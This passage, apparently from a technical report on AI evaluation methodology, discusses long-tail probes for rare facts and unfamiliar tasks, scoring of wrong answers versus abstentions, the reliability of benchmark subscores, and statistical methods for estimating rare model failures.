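The models also differed more on rare words. Among those trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst model on the meaning task was 3.8 times as large in the rarest bin as in the most common one, so a test of only common words would have made these models look much more alike. But the models trained on 10 million words differed slightly less on agreement when the words were rare.

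The count is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Models learned a rare word better from the larger collection even when the word appeared the same number of times in both, presumably because they had learned the surrounding words better. A cut-off such as "fewer than ten appearances" may therefore correspond to different levels of familiarity in different models.

Outsiders can't count words in the training data of most leading models, so they need another way to estimate how rare a subject is. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) used Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as short statements, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing". In each category, a small share of the subjects have most of the statements. The researchers examined 20,000 subjects per category and set the cut-off at the number of statements needed to reach the top 20%. Each category had its own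 cut-off, because a typical artist may have more or fewer statements than a typical city. London was above the cut-off for its category, and Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, was below the one for his. As a further check on rarity, the researchers kept only those subjects below the cut-off that had a Wikipedia page in just one of the three languages studied.

Six open models had to turn sets of these statements into English, Italian or Spanish prose. The benchmark has 1,845 examples. It tests whether a model writes about rare facts as well as it writes about famous subjects. The model doesn't have to remember the facts, because the question includes them.

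In English, the larger model from each of the three families did slightly worse on rare subjects. For closeness in meaning to a reference answer, Llama scored 0.61 on rare subjects and 0.65 on common ones, Gemma 0.63 and 0.66, and Qwen 0.65 and 0.69. In Italian, these scores showed no consistent difference, and Gemma did better on rare subjects when scored on words shared with the reference, at 0.64 against 0.59. Draetta and colleagues suggest that models embellish their descriptions of famous people, which takes them further from the reference. Given one fact about Karl Marx's wife and another about his lack of citizenship, one model added that he was "apathetic toward citizenship".

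This is weak evidence of a general disadvantage for rare subjects. The differences are small and change direction depending on the measure, and the rare and common examples contain different facts. LongTail-Swap gives a clearer result because it controls for more of the ways rare and common examples differ, although its models are tiny by current standards.

Badhe and colleagues argue in their survey that standard suites such as MMLU and BIG-bench largely leave out the tail. Designers often take questions from human exams or Wikipedia-based trivia, so local history, indigenous knowledge of plants and niche technical specifications rarely appear. The argument is plausible, but it relies more on how people assembled the tests than on a count of how rare the tested facts are. They also propose that designers report results separately by a fact's frequency and by its importance in its field.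 This is useful whether or not the argument holds, because a fact that is rare on the web may be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Even a good system often won't know a rare fact, so it matters what the system does when it doesn't know. Suppose two systems each answer 30 of 100 obscure questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to the remaining 70, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and says "I don't know" 65 times. Both have an accuracy of 30%, but the second is much safer to rely on, especially because people tend to ask about obscure subjects when they can't check the answer themselves.

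Plain accuracy encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns 0. If the system's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the system should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. The designer should choose a penalty that reflects how harmful a wrong answer would be in the intended use.

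AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Intelligence Index, shows how much leading models differ in this respect. Artificial Analysis reported these hallucination rates in October and November 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*:

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
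| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The hallucination rate doesn't show how much a model knows, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. Results from a probe for rare facts should therefore include the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, ideally for each level of rarity.

### Matched pairs

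A system may fail an unfamiliar task because the task is unfamiliar or because it is hard. A matched pair of tests helps separate these explanations. The designer builds a familiar and an unfamiliar version of a test in the same way, and uses the difference between the scores to estimate the effect of familiarity.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is the familiar half of one such pair. It has 100 positions, and a model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch generated the positions with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. Each game began with six random moves by each side, which soon leads to positions that nobody has studied, and then Stockfish played on at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch then used Stockfish at full strength to find positions where the player had missed the single best move. It removed the most obvious ones, such as those where the best move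 was to capture an undefended piece.

Every leading model scored below 40% when Epoch published the test in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, the highest of the 55 results listed in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). In October, Epoch changed how models submit their moves and reran the tests, with broadly similar scores. Five experienced human players tried 20 puzzles each, and the best two scored 75%. Their puzzles were a little harder than average, since AI models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set.

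The unfamiliar half is Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), which also has 100 positions, each with a single best next move. They come from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch doesn't reveal which one, and it withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' answers, to keep developers from preparing for this particular test. The puzzles are "unfamiliar" in the sense that the models have probably had little training on them, though they may have learned the game's rules well.

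Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) reported that models had improved at the mystery game, although it seemed unlikely that developers had trained them on it. This is evidence that models can improve at tasks they haven't practised. The article gives no figures for the improvement, so it doesn't show how much of the models' skill at chess depends on familiarity.

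Even with both scores, the raw gap could mislead, because the mystery game may be harder than chess. A designer can correct for this with a reference group that has equal experience of both games. If F is the score on the familiar version and U is the score on the unfamiliar one, then:

familiarity effect = (F − U for the model) − (F − U for the reference group)

Suppose a model scores 60% on chess and 40% on the other game, while people who have just learned both games score 30% and 25%. The model's gap is 20 points, but 5 of those seem to come from the difference in difficulty, since the beginners show a 5-point gap too. That leaves 15 points for familiarity. Epoch's five chess players wouldn't be a suitable reference group because they have years of practice at chess.

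Two versions of a task are easier to match when they share more of their content. MirrorCode asks models to write large software packages from scratch. A designer can keep the package the same and change only the programming language, from one with a lot of example code online to one with very little. Epoch reports that models do nearly as well in the rare languages as in the common ones. Rare languages may also have fewer ready-made tools, which would widen the gap, so a small gap is fairly strong evidence that programming skill carries over. But most programming languages share basic ideas such as loops and functions, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that don't closely resemble anything in the training data. Epoch considers the evidence on those tasks much less clear.

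### A chess study with three degrees of familiarity

A designer can also vary familiarity in steps. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 chess positions. Each familiar position had appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the less familiar positions, the researchers started a normal game, made ten random moves for each side, and discarded any position in the database. For the least familiar, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing legal positions that would almost never arise in a real game.

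The models had to suggest the strongest move. Most ran at their lowest reasoning setting. These are the percentages of illegal moves for the two newest models:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models hadn't fully learned the rules. This is stronger evidence than a decline in the quality of legal moves, which could happen because the random positions are harder.

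Other explanations are still possible. In a random position, the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal, so a player with a weak grasp of the rules would make more mistakes there even if familiarity didn't matter. The researchers propose a follow-up using rare positions matched for the number of legal moves, which would help settle this. They also counted answers in invalid notation as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its "illegal moves". The overall pattern held, though, when they scored the moves in a second notation.

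The researchers used Stockfish to estimate how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move the maximum. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of about 51 per move on well-known positions and 846 on random ones. With moderate reasoning, it lost 12 and 299. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning widened the gap, because the loss on random positions went from 16 times the loss on well-known ones to 25 times. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287. Both descriptions are correct, so a designer should decide before testing whether to report the ratio or the difference, and explain why.

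The ratio also partly reflects the positions themselves. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from about 4 to 54 across the three sets, a 14-fold difference close to GPT-5's 16-fold difference with minimal reasoning. Leela isn't a perfect control, because it learned by playing against itself and may also have been less used to random positions, but its results make it hard to attribute the whole ratio to something specific to language models.

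The limits the study found may also not be permanent. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, and Pleiss and colleagues note that leading models scored below 1% when it was released. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The newest systems can evidently handle some unfamiliar tasks, and a probe that tightly limits how much they can reason or remember may greatly exaggerate their weakness.

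### Rating how unusual an item is

ADeLe's atypicality scale, which rates how unlikely a model is to have met something like an item before, offers a way to study familiarity without writing a second test. Zhou and colleagues give examples for each level:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | "What is 2 + 2?" |
| 1 | "What is the derivative of sin(x)?" |
| 2 | A problem from the Mathematical Olympiad |
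| 3 | Adding a 16-digit number to a 17-digit one |
| 4 | Inventing a measurement system that expresses accuracy through shapes |
| 5+ | Designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations |

The scale separates rarity from difficulty quite well. Most people would find the Olympiad problem far harder than the long addition, but it has a lower atypicality score because similar problems are easier to find.

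A designer could use the ratings to choose items that differ in atypicality but make similar demands on every other scale, then compare a system's success rates on the typical and unusual ones. ADeLe may not have many such items, because unusual items also tend to be more demanding in other ways. It also has no items at the far end of the atypicality scale, because all its items come from existing benchmarks, and the rubric requires any task found in a standard test or benchmark to be rated below level 5. The designer would need to write the most unusual items.

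### How can outsiders know what is unfamiliar?

The main difficulty with all these methods is that outsiders usually don't know what was in a model's training data. GPT-4o, which rated the ADeLe items, had to judge from the item alone. Chess databases and Wikidata are only substitutes for that data. A position that never occurred in a master's game could still have been in a synthetic training set. Designers therefore have to infer that an item is unfamiliar, and they have several ways to support that inference.

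Testers can create the items themselves. Epoch's chess positions appear in no other source, so a model can't have memorised the answers before they were published, though it may still have practised on similar puzzles. Keeping the kind of task secret, as with the mystery game, makes such practice less likely too. But testers have to send the items to the company that runs the model, so secrecy depends partly on what the company does with them. Patel and colleagues used services whose terms prohibit training on the data.

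Splitting the items into public and private sets can reveal leaks later. Patel and colleagues published 615 of their 820 problems and kept the other 205 private. If a later model does much better on the public problems, and earlier models scored equally well on both sets, the public problems have probably leaked into its training data. Similar scores would be evidence against a leak, but they wouldn't show that the tasks were unfamiliar, because the developer could have trained the model on many similar problems.

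With open models, researchers can also use the probability a model assigns to an item as an indirect measure of its rarity. Draetta and colleagues did this for the names of their rare and common subjects. The rare names generally received lower probabilities, which supports using Wikidata as a guide to rarity. The support is only partial, because an unusual spelling can also lower a name's probability. The evidence is more convincing when several indirect measures agree, and when performance falls steadily from familiar to unfamiliar items and not just between one pair.

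Secrecy makes it harder for others to find mistakes. In October 2026, the auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed Chess Puzzles and approved it, but found that several Claude models often used up their text allowance before submitting a move. The test had treated these cases as wrong answers. Epoch then changed the software so that a model could continue or give an immediate answer. A similar fault in a secret test could look like a weakness with unfamiliar tasks, so designers should let an independent auditor examine the private items under a confidentiality agreement.

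### Rare failures on familiar tasks

The third kind of probe uses tasks that a system can nearly always do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam. It tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly reworded (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from one of Google's competitors, scored 92.4%.

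Requiring a model to answer correctly on every repeated attempt exposes occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right 99.9% of the time, an ordinary test with one attempt will almost never catch it making a mistake. If it has to answer correctly 100 times in a row, it will fail about 10% of the time. The designer should record random slips separately from mistakes that a particular wording causes every time, because asking several times and taking the most common answer helps only with the random ones.

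The items should be easy by an independent standard, such as whether nearly all adults answer them correctly. If designers keep only questions they have seen a model get wrong, they introduce the same bias as in Humanity's Last Exam, and the model will look less reliable than it is. Estimating the rate of a rare failure also takes far more attempts than most benchmarks allow.

### How probes differ from aggregate benchmarks

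Probes and aggregate benchmarks differ partly in how people use the results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles and MirrorCode among the 59 sources of evidence about general capability that feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The combined score doesn't show the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar versions. The table describes typical practice, and some tests have features of both.

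| | Long-tail probe | Aggregate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Deliberately takes many items from rare cases, or repeats easy items many times | Covers a field broadly, often with questions from exams or existing datasets |
| Item selection | By frequency, familiarity or ease, ideally without looking at the tested systems' answers | By subject and quality, and often by difficulty for current models |
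| Secrecy | Often essential for unfamiliar tasks; less important for repeated easy questions | Often public, sometimes with a private portion |
| Scoring | Separate results for rare and common items, the gap between matched versions, wrong answers and abstentions, or success on every attempt | Usually the average percentage correct |
| Size | May be only 100 items for a narrow comparison, but needs enough in each group, or very many attempts for rare failures | Often thousands of items, with few in any rare group |
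| Use | Finding a particular weakness and investigating its cause | Comparing systems overall and tracking general progress |

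## How reliable are axis scores and long-tail probes?

A score is reliable to the extent that it would come out the same with other items or other runs. For an axis score, the number of items matters most. If a system succeeds on a share p of n independent items, the standard error of that share, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% margin is ±1.96 standard errors. Suppose a suite has ten axes of 100 items each, and a system gets half the items right on every axis. Each axis score then has a standard error of 5 points and a margin of about ±10. The average uses all 1,000 items, so its margin is only about ±3. The gap between two axis scores includes the chance error in both, so its standard error is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points and its margin is ±14.

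A system that scores 56% for planning and 44% for attention could therefore have the same true success rate on both. Picking the largest gap in a profile makes the problem worse, because ten axes form 45 pairs. If the true rate were 50% on every axis, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 15 points on average. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if that gap exceeded about 22 points.

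### Related items, repeated runs and wrong answer keys

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied these standard methods to language models and added corrections for tests that break the formula's assumptions. One assumption is that the items are independent. Five questions about the same passage are not, because a system that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. If the items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of:

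√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An axis with 20 passages and five questions on each would have a margin of ±17 points instead of ±10 if scores on the same passage had a correlation of 0.5. In data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats 250 math problems in several languages. The increase was only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so testers have to calculate the effect for each test.

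A system's answers can also change from one run to the next. The ±10 margin already includes this variation if the slips on different items are independent, and repeating the items can remove most of it. If Var(x) is the variance in the system's chance of success across items, σ² is the average variance between runs on one item, and K is the number of runs, then:

SE² = (Var(x) + σ²/K) / n

Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. With 100 items per axis, the margins would be:

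| Score | 1 run | 4 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten axes | ±3.1 | ±2.2 | ±2.0 |
| One axis | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±6.2 |
| Gap between two axes | ±13.9 | ±9.8 | ±8.8 |
| Gap between two systems on one axis | ±12.7 | ±8.0 | ±6.7 |

Ten runs of the same 100 items take about as much computing time as one run of 1,000 items, but the larger set would reduce the margin of error for an axis to ±3, compared with ±6 for the ten runs. A tester who treats the ten runs as 1,000 independent results will wrongly report ±3. Repeating items is most useful when new ones are hard to write.

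The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' chances of success on the same items. When the same items are hard for both systems, subtracting their results item by item cancels some of the effect of the choice of items. This doesn't work for two axes, because each axis has its own items. Comparing two systems on one axis is therefore more precise than comparing two axes of one system, especially after several runs.

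Miller advises against setting a model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero to avoid repeated runs. In a simple true-or-false test, this turns an item with a 60% chance of success into a certain success and one with a 40% chance into a certain failure. Repeated runs then agree perfectly, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The margin of error is therefore as wide as for one noisy run, and further runs can't narrow it.

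Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example that needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference. The stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. The example also assumes no variation between runs. If each model answers each question once, the same formula gives about 3,600 questions. On an axis of 100 items, two models would then have to differ by about 18 points for an 80% chance of detection.

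Neither repeating the test nor adding more items of the same quality will reduce the error caused by wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%. This hardly affects comparisons between systems with middling scores, but it can hide most of the remaining differences between systems near the top. Reviewers should check items where several strong systems give the same answer and are marked wrong. They should also check a random sample of the rest, since a wrong key can reward a wrong answer.

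### When does an axis score tell more than the total?

Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between test-takers, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The same test is less reliable when the test-takers are closer in ability. For example, an axis with 100 items and a standard error of 5 points has a reliability of about 0.85 if the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, but only 0.26 among leading systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

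The gap between two axes is usually less reliable than either score. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, r₁₂ is the correlation between them, and both scores are equally spread out, then:

reliability of the difference = ((r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂)

If two axes each have a reliability of 0.85 and their correlation is 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks, the reliability of the gap between their scores is (0.85 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) = 0.44. More than half of the variation in the gaps is therefore noise, because subtraction removes what the two scores have in common, which is most of the real information, but keeps the errors of both. If a system's gap is 20 points wider than the average system's, the best estimate is that about 9 of those points are real.

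| Correlation between the axes | Reliability of the difference (each axis 0.85) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 |

Educational testers have the same problem with subscores, such as a mathematics score within a general exam. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes guidelines for deciding which subscores to report, and *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) explains the resulting test. The test compares two estimates of a person's true mathematics score, which is the average they would get over many equivalent exams. One estimate uses only the observed mathematics score, and the other uses only the total score. The subscore adds value if the first estimate has the smaller average squared error.

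The test compares how much each score reduces that error. For the subscore, the reduction equals its reliability. For the total of k axes that all have reliability r, correlation c and the same spread, it works out as:

(r + (k − 1)c)² / (r × k × (1 + (k − 1)c))

With ten axes, a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.73, the total score predicts a system's true planning score very slightly better than its measured planning score does (0.856 versus 0.850). With only two axes, the predictions are almost equally good (0.849 versus 0.850).

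Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut for designers:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation

The corrected correlation is the correlation between the subscore and the rest of the test, adjusted for the unreliability of both. If the equation gives a value above 1, the subscore is worth reporting. The ten-axis example gives 0.97, so it falls just short. The equation was derived from simulated licensing exams, so it is only a first check for AI suites, but it reached the same decisions as Haberman's test on all 12 subscores of two real exams.

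Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of 25 exams had no subscore with added value. In simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 items and a corrected correlation below about 0.85 with the others to add value. They also split one teachers' exam into three short forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science items. On the first form, 384 people did well in mathematics and badly in science. Only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science on each of the other forms. Among the 373 people with the opposite pattern, about half did better in science the next time.

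### Subscores on AI benchmarks

AI researchers routinely report subscores. In the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 363 of 454 entries on language model benchmarks gave scores for subsets of the task. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examined whether such scores are justified for Humanity's Last Exam by testing whether its eight subjects behave like separate abilities. That question is closely related to the one Haberman's test addresses, though the paper didn't use his test.

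The researchers analysed 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. When the researchers simulated 29 models that had only one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average. The observed 3.5% was consistent with chance because it fell below the simulations' 4.2% threshold. The method would have detected separate subject abilities about 79% of the time if their correlation was 0.8, but would usually have missed them if it was 0.9.

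In a second check, however, the models' rankings changed from subject to subject more than they would if the models differed in only one ability. The median rank correlation between subjects was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the simulations, and fewer than 1% of the simulations gave a value that low. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities, although small differences may exist. The simulations are the most useful part of their method for other designers. Short subtests would lower the correlation even if there were only one ability, so without the simulations, 0.43 would look like much stronger evidence of separate abilities than it is.

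The total score was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.96 when the researchers compared two halves of the test. But precision dropped sharply at the level of the two or three strongest models, the ones buyers and researchers most want to compare. High reliability across a varied pool therefore doesn't guarantee that a test can separate the leaders. Total scores can also be unreliable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a reliability of only 0.58 for the general ability it estimated from the raw scores on Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard.

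Haberman's test is hard to apply to an AI suite because there are so few systems. Exams have thousands of takers, so their correlations are fairly precise. With 29 systems, a measured correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.87. All ten axes would clearly add value at 0.50, but none would at 0.87. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that the test doesn't account for this sampling error, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to add significance tests. A designer with a few dozen systems will often have to report an inconclusive result.

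If an axis fails, the designer can write more items, merge it with a similar axis or report a weighted average of the axis score and the total. In the ten-axis example, the best weighted average reduces the error by 0.91, compared with about 0.85 for either score alone. Sinharay and colleagues illustrate the weighted average with an imaginary candidate who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics but has a nearly average total. Her mathematics score alone gives an estimate of 13.1, her total alone gives 18.3, and the weighted average gives 14.4.

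The weighted average is more accurate for most test-takers, but it pulls unusual scores towards the expected pattern. This can hide the isolated weaknesses that the suite is supposed to reveal, so the designer should publish the original score as well. Haberman's test is also of little use for detecting a weakness that every system shares, such as a score of zero for long-term memory storage. However, zero successes on 100 suitable items still means that the true success rate is probably below 3%.

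### What zero failures can establish

The same reasoning applies to rare failures. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. A system with no failures in 300 trials may therefore still fail nearly 1% of the time, and it takes 300,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000.

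That test is also hard to pass. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. Even one that fails once in a million has only a 74% chance. A designer who wants reliable systems to pass has to allow a few failures and run more trials.

Estimating a small failure rate takes even more trials. The relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about ten million trials. A 95% margin of error within 10% of the rate would take about 38 million.

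Wrong answer keys are especially harmful when real failures are rare. If one key in 1,000 is wrong and a system fails on one item in 10,000, the wrong keys will produce ten times as many apparent failures as the system's real errors do.

Probes for rare facts and unfamiliar tasks usually have much higher failure rates, so the ordinary margins apply. With 100 positions in each test, the gap between a model's scores on Epoch AI's chess test and Mystery Game Puzzles has a margin of up to ±14 points. The familiarity effect is the model's gap minus a reference group's gap. If all four scores had independent errors of the same size, the effect's margin would be about ±20 points, so the range around the 15-point effect in the earlier example would include zero. Giving people and models the same positions should narrow the margin somewhat.

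### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Most testers could not afford ten million runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by looking for the inputs on which a model tends to fail. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

The researchers turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. Each model answered each version several times, and its most common answer counted as final. This removes most random errors and leaves the mistakes a model makes repeatedly on the same version.

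These mistakes clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In one of them, it calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions with a "1" for cups of water, which often led it to convert cups into teaspoons.

The cross-entropy method uses this pattern to choose inputs:

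1. Start by making every value in every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of inputs, run the model and keep the inputs on which it failed.
3. Make the values that appear often among those failures somewhat more likely, then draw another batch. Kim and colleagues used ten rounds.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that every input can still appear.

The failure rate in the new sample will be far too high, because the tester has deliberately chosen difficult inputs. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure. If P(z) is the original probability of input z, Q(z) is its probability in the new sample, and f(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from N draws is:

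estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

Suppose 1% of all inputs are risky, the model fails on 10% of those, and it never fails on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about one failure. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 inputs risky, the model will fail on about 50. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because risky inputs are 50 times as common in this sample as in the original distribution. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.1%. Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate, compared with about 100% for the random sample. Random sampling would need about 53 times as many runs to be equally precise.

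The largest saving in the study was 156-fold, for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit. With 16 answers per vote, nearly all of its failures there involved one multiplication, 35 × 43. Only six of the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes at the same setting gave more than a tenfold saving, and the median was just under threefold. Savings were smallest where failures were common or widely scattered.

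### What the search can miss

The search can't improve on random sampling until it has found some failures. If a model fails on one input in 100,000 and the tester draws 5,000 in each of ten rounds, there is a 61% chance of finding no failures, and the sampling stays as random as it was at the start. Kim and colleagues excluded nine of their 27 pairs of models and templates because they had observed no failures in about 100,000 inputs. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, or about 17 failures in 100,000, so they didn't demonstrate the method at five nines.

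Finding one cluster of failures can also lead testers to overlook another. In the example with risky inputs, an ordinary input has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single unexpected failure among the 500 ordinary inputs would triple the estimate. If such failures exist but none appears in the sample, the estimate will be too low, and the margin of error will be too narrow because it is calculated from the same sample. The formula is right on average over many repetitions, but that may not help a tester who can run only one.

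The search also adjusts each blank separately, so it can learn that 35 and 43 are risky but can't directly represent that they are risky only together. This approach suits templates with a few independent blanks. Free-form requests don't have obvious blanks, so a tester would need another way to describe them.

The models were small, and ordinary users don't usually take a vote among 16 answers. On the sugar problem, Qwen's estimated failure rate was 0.295% with four votes and 0.020% with 16. The rate for single answers could be higher than either. The researchers also reused a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per input instead of running the models afresh. For pairs with no failures, they report an upper limit of about 0.0005% from a million draws. Because many of those draws repeat the same stored answers, the limit is weaker evidence than a million new runs would be.

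A precise estimate for one template is weak evidence about arithmetic in general. With 16 votes, Qwen's failure rate ranged from no observed failures on one template to 7.2% on another. The ranking of the models also varied by template. Gemini failed less often than gpt-oss on a problem about rolling dice (0.3% against 2.6%) but more often on one about popcorn (2.6% against 0.4%). Because versions of the same template are related, the study has a sample of only nine templates for a claim about arithmetic. Its margins apply only to the versions that each template can produce.

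### Reaching rare failures in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a different estimator, subset simulation. It needs a score for how severe each response is, such as its length, and reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

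In one case, they estimated how often Qwen3-14B would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. They first ran 1,000 prompts, and the longest 10% of responses had at least 440 tokens. They then made small random changes to the prompts that produced those long responses, keeping a change only if the response stayed above 440 tokens, until they had another set of 1,000. The longest 10% of these responses had at least 645 tokens. In a third set, built the same way above 645 tokens, 33.1% reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 0.33%.

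This took 2,800 runs. Each additional step takes 900 more runs and reaches events about ten times as rare, whereas random sampling would need ten times as many runs for the same relative precision. But the later prompts are variations on earlier ones, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent prompts.

| | Cross-entropy search with weights | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|
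| What it needs | Some actual failures early in the search | A graded score that rises towards the failure |
| How it forms the estimate | Weighted average of the failures | Product of the shares that pass each level |
| Where it works best | Failures cluster on a few values | Severe cases resemble milder ones |
| What it can miss | Failures outside the clusters it has found | Failures that appear without a milder version |
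| Lowest rate estimated in the study | About 0.017% | About 0.023% |

Subset simulation needs a graded score, so it suits a probe for excessively long answers better than one for wrong sums, since a sum is usually just right or wrong. A tester could score sums by the share of repeated attempts that fail, but every evaluation would then need many runs.

Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with random sampling in four cases. They ran their own method five times in each case, and the averages agreed with the random-sampling results within the margin of error. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates, where checking by random sampling would take too many samples. Both estimators also depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. When Eshra and colleagues changed how they generated prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of more than 50.

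### Saving items on ordinary axes

Item selection can reduce the number of items a tester must run on an ordinary axis. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) selects items by their demands, using 16 of the scales that Zhou and colleagues developed for ADeLe. GPT-4o rates every item on these scales, and an algorithm groups items with similar ratings. The tester runs only the item nearest the centre of each group and weights its result by the group's size. The method combines this weighted score with a second estimate, which uses the selected results to predict success from each demand level.

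On a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 items, a selection of about 72 items (0.25%) predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% margin for the small selection is about ±8 points, so it is suitable for a rough check during development but not for separating models with similar scores.

The advantage mostly disappeared with larger selections. With 0.5% of the items, random selection had an error of 2.7 points and *Scales++* had 2.8. With 1%, the errors were 2.1 and 1.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method did clearly better with 1% of the items (3.5 points against 5.3) but only slightly better with 2% (2.9 against 3.2). Its main benefit over other selection methods is that it doesn't need results from earlier models, which makes it practical for a new or private suite.

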